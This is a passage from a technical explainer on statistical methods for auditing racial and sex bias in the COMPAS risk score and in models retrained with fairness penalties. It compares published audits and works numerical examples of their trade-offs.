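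Gitiaux and Rangwala look for the set of similar people among whom the output depends most strongly on race. They first reweight the data so that a person's other features no longer predict race. They then train a classifier to predict where race and output coincide, which is possible only if the output helps predict race for some of these people. Finally, they increase the weight on people for whom race and output do not coincide, which gradually shrinks the set until it contains the most severe disparity.

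Their measure of violation combines the share of people affected with the size of the disparity:

γ = α × [r / (1 + r) − 1/2].

Here r is the ratio of the two groups' rates, and α is the share of all people who are in the set and received the relevant output. With prior felonies, charge level, age and juvenile record held fixed, γ was 0.024 for race (standard deviation 0.004 across 100 random splits of the data) and −0.0001 for sex (standard deviation 0.0006).

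The value of 0.024 is larger than it looks, because γ cannot exceed half of α. The audit counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, which covers about a tenth of people in the data. A three-to-one disparity among all of those people would give a γ of about 0.024.

In the worst-treated subgroup, people had on average fewer than one prior felony. COMPAS rated 6% of its Black members and 2% of the others as high risk. The ratio in the whole population was similar, at 14% to 5%, so the search found a subgroup where differences in criminal history could not account for the disparity, rather than one where the relative disparity was much larger. Gitiaux and Rangwala also audited a different output from ProPublica's main one. They describe it as high risk of violent recidivism, and the percentages fit the violence score, since 27% of Black defendants have a general score of 8 or more.

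Bénesse and colleagues used the Cramér-von Mises sensitivity index. For each score threshold, the index calculates the share of variance in whether defendants score at or below it that is explained by a given variable. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to thresholds at common scores and to those that divide defendants more evenly. Bénesse and colleagues concluded that COMPAS makes virtually no use of gender or ethnicity but does use age and number of priors.

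The index for race is easy to calculate from the table of the ten scores by race, for Black and white defendants. With two groups, the share of variance at each threshold is φ², and the weighted average is 0.050, which is barely visible as a bar on a chart from 0 to 1. Its square root is 0.22, close to the φ of 0.24 for ProPublica's threshold. The finding that race is nearly unused thus comes from the same dependence that ProPublica reported, shown on a squared scale. Even on another scale, the ordinary index could not show what the algorithm uses, because it holds no other factors fixed.

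A second, independent version of the index holds all the other recorded variables fixed. It was zero for race, but also for every other variable, including age and priors. Bénesse and colleagues infer that COMPAS does not rely on any single variable. But the score is built partly from age, and the index is still zero for age, so its zero for race is weak evidence that race plays no role.

They also applied the ordinary index to the tool's errors and found race influential. How influential it is depends on how errors are defined. If predictions are classed only as right or wrong, ProPublica's counts for scores of 5 or more give a φ of 0.03 between race and error, because 36% of predictions are wrong for Black defendants and 33% for white ones. If the auditor separates overestimates of risk from underestimates, ρ rises to 0.10, because the two groups' errors tend in opposite directions.

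Quan and colleagues drew a graph of related variables for each racial group. The general score was linked to reoffending only among Black defendants, while the violence score had a direct link to reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants.

These graphs show whether the score adds anything to age, sex and record in predicting reoffending. They cannot show whether the score depends on race, because race is not a variable in any of them. The procedure also deletes weak links to keep each graph simple, and it mistakenly deletes more of them when a group is small. A link that appears for one race and not for another may therefore reflect a small difference in strength that put the two links on opposite sides of the cutoff. The reversal between the two scores makes this explanation more likely.

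### Which results conflict

| Audit | Output | Held fixed | Result for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | General score of 5 or more | Age band, sex, priors, charge, reoffending | Odds ratio of 1.61 |
| Adler and colleagues | Stand-ins for low, medium and high | Nothing; race removed from other inputs | Accuracy falls by 0.24 or 0.06 |
| Gitiaux and Rangwala | Violence score of 8 or more | Age, charge, adult and juvenile record | Violation of 0.024 |
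| Bénesse and colleagues, ordinary index | Decile score | Nothing | Near 0 |
| Bénesse and colleagues, independent index | Decile score | All other recorded variables | 0, as for every variable |
| Quan and colleagues | Link between score and reoffending | Age, sex, record | Links differ by race |

Most rows are compatible because they report results on different questions. The results for sex are compatible too. ProPublica found that women were 19% more likely than comparable men to get a higher general score, while Gitiaux and Rangwala found no such difference for the highest violence scores.

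One of the two real disagreements is between the decision tree and the SVM of Adler and colleagues. Both models used the same data and were equally accurate, but race had four times as much influence in one as in the other. At least one of them must therefore give a poor estimate of race's influence on COMPAS.

The other disagreement is about whether the general score depends on race among people with the same age and record. ProPublica's regression implies it does, the independent index of Bénesse and colleagues implies it does not, and Rudin and colleagues consider the dependence unproven. The index is the weakest evidence of the three, for the reason given above. Rudin and colleagues' objection about age is more serious, and could be tested by repeating the regression with exact ages and a nonlinear relation between age and score. If some dependence on race remained, the missing questionnaire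 answers could still explain it.

### Subgroups that an overall figure hides

A tool can have a low ρ for race and still treat some group within a race unreasonably. For example, suppose a tool scores 5,000 people, 2,500 from each of two races. It flags all of 100 young women of one race and 40% of everyone else. The flag rates by race are then 42.4% and 40%, which gives a φ of 0.02. With 5,000 people, chance alone often produces a value that high.

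Testing race and sex separately can completely miss a tool's dependence on the combination of the two. If a tool flags all Black men and all white women and nobody else, and the four groups are the same size, φ is 0 for race and 0 for sex. An auditor would find that ρ is 1 only by treating the combination as a single attribute with four values.

When an auditor examines every combination of factors, some will look bad by chance. Testing 50 independent groups at the usual 5% significance level gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the tool is perfectly fair. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) offers two procedures that control this risk using only a file of predictions and outcomes.

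The first flags groups that fare badly. Applied to false positive rates, it works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points above the average rate.
2. Calculate how far each group's rate is above the average.
3. Resample the file many times and recalculate, to find how much each group's gap varies by chance.
4. Convert each group's excess over the tolerance into a p-value.
5. Sort the p-values. With 50 groups and a target of 10%, compare the smallest with 0.002, the second smallest with 0.004, and so on in steps of 0.002. Find the last one that is below its limit, and flag that group and all those before it.

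The target of 10% is a false discovery rate. On average, at most a tenth of the flagged groups should be there by mistake.

The second procedure certifies groups that fare acceptably. It gives every group a bound on its disparity, and all the bounds hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This standard is stricter because Cherian and Candès consider a false assurance of fairness more harmful than a false alarm. The auditor needs both procedures because failing to flag a group does not show that it fares acceptably. Suppose a group contains 20 people who did not reoffend, and the tool flagged 55% of them against an average of 32%. The p-value would be about 0.05, far too high for the audit to flag the group, although its true rate could well be that high.

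Cherian and Candès applied the procedures to about 50 combinations of race, sex and age in the COMPAS data. The groups they flagged for high false positive rates included young Black defendants and most other groups under 25. An audit by race alone would miss the high rates among young defendants of other races.

When they tested instead how often people with high scores reoffended, they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. The rate in each group was at least 5 points below average, so a high score overstated these women's risk. They also certified with 90% confidence that the rate was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants as a whole than for white defendants. That supports Northpointe's claim that a high score was no less accurate for Black defendants. The 2,525 people in this comparison match the filtered file, which contains the surplus reoffenders that Barenstein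 found. However, correcting that error in the larger file widened the gap.

Unlike ρ, these procedures require the auditor to list the groups and choose a tolerance in advance. They compare each group with an average and hold fixed only the attributes that define the groups, so they do not test whether criminal history explains a disparity.

### Condor: removing legitimate factors from a ranking

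Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, present a method called Condor for auditors who see a ranking of people and their features but can't query the system that produced it. It tests whether the ranking depends on protected attributes among people with the same task-relevant features, without sorting anyone into strata:

1. For each pair of people, calculate how similar they are in their task-relevant features, in their protected attributes and in their positions in the ranking. This gives three square tables of similarities.
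2. Remove from the second and third tables whatever the features can predict. In matrix form, multiply each table on both sides by I − K(K + nεI)⁻¹, where K is the table for the features, I is the identity matrix, n is the number of people and ε is a small constant.
3. Convert the remaining similarities into distances and calculate the distance correlation between them. The result, between 0 and 1, is the Protected Attribution Score.
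4. Fit a model that predicts the protected attributes from the features. Use it to generate 1,000 artificial sets of attributes, which by construction have no further connection with the ranking.
5. Recalculate the score for each artificial set. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as high as the real one.

The Protected Attribution Score depends on the size and spread of the data, so Ferrara and colleagues warn against comparing it across datasets. The audit's conclusion is based on the p-value rather than the score.

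The tests of Condor used artificial rankings of 1,000 people, with controlled weights for the protected attributes. Condor detected direct influence and gave no false positives, while a competing test based on partial distance correlation gave false positives almost everywhere. As a check, random noise replaced the protected attribute in rankings built from the COMPAS and census income data. Condor correctly found no influence, but two of its three competitors reported one.

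The COMPAS experiment also shows that when Condor finds no influence, a modest direct effect is still possible. Ferrara and colleagues mixed a prediction of reoffending based on the task-relevant features with one based on the protected attributes. When the second prediction had less than half the weight, none of the methods detected any influence. The paper describes this as correct, but the mixture gave the protected attributes influence by design. Race and similar attributes predict reoffending only weakly, so a weight of 40% changes the ranking less than one might expect.

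Condor's second part combines this conditional test with an ordinary test of overall dependence and gives each combination a causal reading.

| | Unrelated given the features | Related given the features |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated overall | No influence | "Causally impossible" |
| Related overall | Indirect influence | Direct influence |

The second numerical case at the start of this section, where φ was 0 overall and 0.41 within strata, falls in the cell marked impossible, yet it can occur. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no causal diagram connects attribute and ranking only after the features are fixed. In the numerical case, the tool's output depends on the group even before the features are fixed, but the effects in the two strata cancel. The proof also requires faithfulness, the assumption that effects never cancel exactly. A developer who sets a different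 threshold for each race to equalize flag rates produces this kind of cancellation, so an auditor should treat a result in that cell as a finding.

The label "direct influence" is accurate only if the ranking had no inputs except the recorded features and the protected attributes. COMPAS had many others, so dependence that runs through an unrecorded answer about employment would also be labeled direct influence.

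In a final experiment, Ferrara and colleagues audited rankings taken directly from five datasets, including COMPAS. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but race showed a direct influence in the census income data. They say the COMPAS ranking orders people by likelihood of recidivism, which could mean the decile score or the recorded outcome. If it was the score, the overall test should have found a relation with race, since a ρ of 0.29 among more than 5,000 people is far above what chance would produce.

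An auditor running Condor on the decile scores has to break ties, because the method requires a strict order and hundreds of defendants share each score. Breaking ties at random adds noise unrelated to race, so it can reduce the measured dependence but not create any.

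## Re-auditing a model trained to reduce the dependence

When an audit finds that a model's output depends strongly on race, the developer can retrain the model with a penalty on that dependence. The developer can then usually report that the dependence has almost disappeared. An auditor still has to audit the retrained model, because a model with a low penalty can still treat groups differently in ways the penalty doesn't cover. Outsiders can't retrain COMPAS, so researchers train replacement models on ProPublica's data.

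### How the penalty works

Training normally looks for the model parameters with the lowest loss, a measure of prediction error. With a penalty, it minimizes

loss + w × ρ²(A; output),

where the developer chooses the weight w. A weight of 0 gives the ordinary model, and a larger weight gives up more accuracy for less dependence. For separation, the penalty is ρ² among people who reoffended plus ρ² among people who did not.

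The value of ρ changes whenever the model changes, so training has to recalculate it at every update. Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, give a quick way to do this when the attribute has two values. Suppose a model currently gives two people in group 1 probabilities of reoffending of 0.8 and 0.6, and two people in group 2 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. One update goes as follows:

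1. Count each person as partly high risk and partly low risk, according to these probabilities. Group 1 then makes up 1.4 of the 2.0 people at high risk (70%) and 0.6 of the 2.0 at low risk (30%).
2. Subtract one half from each share. The results, 0.2 for high risk and −0.2 for low risk, are the best coding of the output for guessing the group, apart from scale, so there is no need to search for it.
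3. Hold these two numbers fixed and work out how the penalty responds to each person's probability. Here it falls if the model lowers the probabilities in group 1 or raises those in group 2.
4. Do the same for the prediction loss, add the two effects, and move the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

If the update lowers both probabilities in group 1 by 0.05 and raises both in group 2 by 0.05, ρ falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The numbers in step 2 then become 0.15 and −0.15, so the penalty has a weaker effect on the next update. A model that doesn't receive the group as an input can make such shifts only by changing how it uses inputs that differ between the groups.

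### Three versions of the penalty

Most fairness methods at the time required yes/no variables. In *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019) wanted a penalty that would also work for attributes such as age. They started by requiring ρ to stay below a tolerance within every outcome class, but in training they penalized the chi-squared limit described earlier instead of ρ.

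They tested the penalty on several datasets, including Adult, a standard set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. On Adult, the penalty reduced the gap between groups in the share of high earners correctly identified from 14 points to 3, and accuracy fell from 84% to 83%. Their COMPAS result is less useful. The neural network was 97% accurate even without the penalty, while other models trained on this file reach about 67%, so one of the inputs probably revealed the outcome. The gap was also only 1 point without the penalty, so there was almost nothing to remove.

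Baharlouei and colleagues replace the upper limit with the exact ρ for categorical attributes. With more than two categories, a singular value decomposition replaces steps 1 and 2. They prove that training converges to a point where small parameter changes no longer help, although a better model may exist elsewhere. They merge race and sex into one attribute to penalize both together. In tests with merged attributes, the ρ penalty reduced the gap further than penalties based on ordinary correlation or the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which stopped reducing it at a certain level.

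Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, extended the penalty to several pairs of functions at once. For categorical data, they also found a way to avoid gradual training. Their method looks for the coding f of the inputs that maximizes

(share of f's variance explained by the outcome) − w × (share explained by race).

A single matrix calculation gives the exact answer. For separation, the second term becomes the share that race and outcome explain together. That share includes what the outcome explains alone, so w must stay below 1, or the method would penalize prediction itself.

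For continuous data, Lee and colleagues train neural networks. They update the functions that estimate the correlation five times for every update of the model, so that the estimate keeps pace with changes in the model. The journal version, *A Maximal Correlation Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2022), covers the same three datasets: COMPAS, Adult, and Communities and Crime, which contains statistics on US communities.

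### Results on COMPAS

Lee and colleagues predicted reoffending from charge severity, number of prior crimes and age category, the same three inputs that Hsu and colleagues used to compare classifiers. They kept only Black and white defendants, trained on a random 80% of them and tested on the rest.

For independence, they plotted the area under the ROC curve (AUC) against a discrimination measure. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so guessing gives 0.5. The discrimination measure is the higher group's flag rate divided by the lower group's, minus 1. If COMPAS scores of 5 or more are flagged, the measure is 0.69 by ProPublica's counts.

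Leaving race out of the inputs was not enough to achieve independence with either a logistic regression or a random forest. The penalty produced a smooth curve, and a developer can choose a level of discrimination along it by adjusting w. On COMPAS, the penalty did about as well as a 2017 method that alters the data before training, and on Adult it did better. It was also at least ten times faster. Lee and colleagues took the older method's results from its original paper instead of rerunning it, so the test samples may differ.

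For separation, they plotted accuracy against the difference in equalized opportunity, here the gap between the groups in the share of reoffenders flagged. For COMPAS itself, this gap is 20 percentage points. Compared with ordinary logistic regression, the penalty greatly reduced the gap at similar accuracy. On Adult, it also outperformed adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to predict the attribute from the first model's output. They report no such advantage on COMPAS. The measure also leaves out false positives, which were ProPublica's main complaint, so a model could score perfectly on it and still wrongly flag many more Black defendants than white ones.

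Lee and colleagues show these results as curves. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives numerical results for other penalties on the 6,172-person file, comparing white defendants with everyone else and averaging over ten random splits. The gaps are in percentage points, and some in the last column are calculated from the published percentage reductions.

| Penalty on | Accuracy | AUC | Gap in predictions, everyone | Gap in predictions, reoffenders |
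|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.0% | 0.725 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Difference in average prediction | 65.0% | 0.721 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Mutual information | 67.2% | 0.729 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Difference in internal representations | 64.4% | 0.721 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| HSIC | 64.5% | 0.722 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | 65.6% | 0.727 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Every penalty narrowed both gaps, lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points, and left AUC almost unchanged. These figures come from data that still include the surplus reoffenders Barenstein found.

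### The cost on other data

Liu and colleagues propose the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence as a penalty. It compares the two groups' whole distributions of predictions by measuring how much the distributions overlap relative to how much each overlaps with itself, and it is 0 only if they are identical. Liu and colleagues also compared it with maximal correlation and other dependence measures on the Adult dataset, with sex as the attribute. The last column again covers only people with the positive outcome, here high earners.

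| Penalty on | Accuracy | AUC | Gap, everyone | Gap, high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 0.908 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Difference in average prediction | 82.4% | 0.869 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Maximal correlation | 80.1% | 0.842 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Distance covariance | 82.3% | 0.854 | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.854 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | 83.3% | 0.902 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

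About 75% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting "low" would be right about 75% of the time. The maximal correlation penalty therefore removed about half of the model's advantage over that baseline, and the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty removed about a fifth.

This is weak evidence against maximal correlation as a measure. Liu and colleagues estimated it with neural networks, and they blame its poor result on the noise that the estimation added to training. They could have used the exact calculation by Baharlouei and colleagues instead, since sex has two values in this dataset. The table also shows only one weight for each penalty, and a smaller weight might have preserved more accuracy.

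Giuliani and Lombardi used their polynomial estimates of ρ as penalties. They set a limit on ρ instead of choosing a fixed penalty weight, and penalized only the excess, with a weight that rose automatically while ρ was over the limit. The loss in predictive performance varied widely. On Adult, holding ρ between age and predicted income to 0.2 lowered the AUC from 0.91 to 0.88. In a model of child poverty, with average income as the sensitive attribute and a limit of 0.4, the share of variance explained fell from 0.69 to 0.20. Income and child poverty are so closely related that a model can hardly predict child poverty without its predictions depending on income.

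### Removing dependence from the data itself

A developer can also alter the data until the inputs no longer depend on race, and then train any model on the result. By the data-processing inequality, the output of any model that uses only those inputs will also be independent of race. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) uses the same inequality to argue that this approach can reduce a model's usefulness more than necessary. A model's output may depend on race much less than its inputs do, so repairing all the inputs may remove information that the model could have used without harm.

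Suppose an input has four values. Everyone with value 1 or 2 reoffends, and nobody with value 3 or 4 does. Half of group 1 has value 1 and half has value 3, while half of group 2 has value 2 and half has value 4. The input identifies the group exactly, so its ρ is 1. A model that flags values 1 and 2 is always right and flags half of each group, so its ρ is 0 and it needs no repair. A developer who repaired the data anyway could merge 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 without losing accuracy. But someone who didn't know what the data were for might merge 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, which would make the input useless for predicting reoffending.

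Sohn and colleagues therefore alter the data for a particular prediction task. They penalize ρ between the attribute and the output of a model trained on the altered data, and limit how much the altered data can differ from the original. In a simulation, three other types of model balanced error and fairness better when trained on this data than when trained on data repaired by two older methods.

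Their inequality shows that the extra loss is possible but not how large it is in practice. Complete removal also has the advantage of covering models that nobody has built yet. Sohn and colleagues can guarantee an improvement for such models only under certain conditions, such as the models being accurate enough, so an auditor has to test each model trained on the altered data. The alteration also uses each new person's sensitive attribute, so the auditor should treat the alteration as part of the tool.

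### A different estimator and fresh data

Developers often check a penalized model with the estimator they used to train it. Giuliani and Lombardi say they did this, and that their figures therefore can't show which penalty worked best. If the estimator misses a pattern of dependence, training won't remove it and the check won't find it.

Lee and colleagues found that the choice of dependence measure can change which method looks better. They predicted crime rates in the Communities and Crime data, with the percentage of Black residents as the sensitive attribute. Their penalty was no better than Mary and colleagues' penalty when they measured dependence with Mary and colleagues' estimator, but it was modestly better when they measured mutual information. An auditor of a new risk score can avoid this problem by sorting the scores into ten classes and calculating ρ from the table of race by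 class.

The auditor should also test the model on people who were not in the training data. On the Communities and Crime data, Giuliani and Lombardi set a limit of 0.3. With the neural network penalty, ρ was 0.30 on the training data and 0.46 on the validation data. With the full polynomial penalty, it was 0.28 and 0.37. Each validation set had only about 400 communities, so small-sample bias may account for part of the rise. On their other two datasets, the training and validation values were nearly the same.

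The auditor, not the developer, should draw the new sample. A developer who tries many weights and keeps the one that looks best on the test data has in effect trained on that data. The sample should also come from the place where officials will use the model. In the earlier example where differences in two strata canceled, half of each group had many priors, and φ was 0. In a county where 80% of each group had many priors, the same tool would flag 44% of group 1 and 68% of group 2, and φ would be 0.24.

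Auditing a repaired model requires a larger sample than auditing the original because the remaining dependence is small. With ten score classes and a sample of 1,056 people, a fifth of the 5,278 Black and white defendants in the filtered file, a permutation test would miss a true ρ of 0.12 about one time in five. The auditor should therefore report an upper limit on ρ as well as the test result.

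### Several thresholds

The penalty of Baharlouei and colleagues has a gap that matters when the output is a probability. For a yes/no prediction, it is 0 whenever the two groups have the same average probability. The exact method of Lee and colleagues also compares only group averages, in this case of the coding f. Equal averages do not guarantee equal flag rates, as this example with 100 people in each group shows:

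| Predicted probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Group 2 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

Both groups have an average probability of 0.5, so the penalty is 0. A threshold of 0.5 flags 25% of group 1 and 75% of group 2, which gives a φ of 0.50. A threshold of 0.7 flags 25% of group 1 and nobody in group 2, so the disparity reverses. Since each probability occurs in only one group, ρ between probability and group is 1.

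The auditor should ask for the model's scores as well as its flags, and report the flag rates at every threshold an agency might use. Liu and colleagues list a measure that covers all thresholds, the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves. For scores between 0 and 1, this area is the average gap in flag rates over all possible thresholds, which is 20 points here.

A high ρ can also make a small disparity look large. *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (2023) points out that ρ does not capture scale. If a model gives everyone in one group a probability of 0.51 and everyone in the other 0.49, ρ is 1, the same as with 0.9 and 0.1. The auditor should therefore report the difference in average probability alongside ρ.

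### Error rates and calibration

Reducing ρ to 0 makes sufficiency impossible when the groups' base rates differ. Classifier Q, from the earlier example of the blue and green groups, satisfied sufficiency but not independence. Suppose its developer equalizes the flag rates by flagging another 25 green people, chosen at random from the 75 whom Q did not flag. On average, five of those 25 will reoffend.

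| | Blue | Green, under Q | Green, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Reoffends, among flagged people | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Reoffends, among people not flagged | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 43% | 29% |

The φ between group and flag falls from 0.26 to 0. Among flagged people, the φ between group and reoffending rises from 0 to 0.31, because flagged blue people now have an 80% chance of reoffending and flagged green people have a 50% chance. Accuracy in the green group falls from 80% to 65%.

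A better repair could not avoid this problem. If score and group are unrelated, the gap in reoffending between people with the same score, averaged over all scores, must equal the gap in base rates, which is 15 points here. Even if a developer could flag all 15 remaining green reoffenders, along with ten other green people, the gap would be 10 points among flagged people and 20 among the rest.

In ProPublica's counts, the gap in base rates between Black and white defendants is 12 points, while the gap among people with the same score level is about 4 to 6. Any replacement for COMPAS that made scores independent of race would raise the average gap within score levels to 12 points on the same data, or to about 13 with Barenstein's correction.

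A penalty aimed at independence can also make separation worse. In the Adult comparison by Liu and colleagues, penalizing the difference in average prediction reduced the overall gap between men and women from 16.5 points to 1.3, but increased the gap among high earners from 8.4 to 20.2. In another of their tests on Adult, the share of high-income predictions that were correct differed between men and women by 25 to 37 points with each of five penalties. They give no figure for the unpenalized model, so the penalties may not have caused all of this difference. An auditor can measure a penalty's effect by asking the developer for a version trained with a penalty weight of 0 and testing both versions on the same people.
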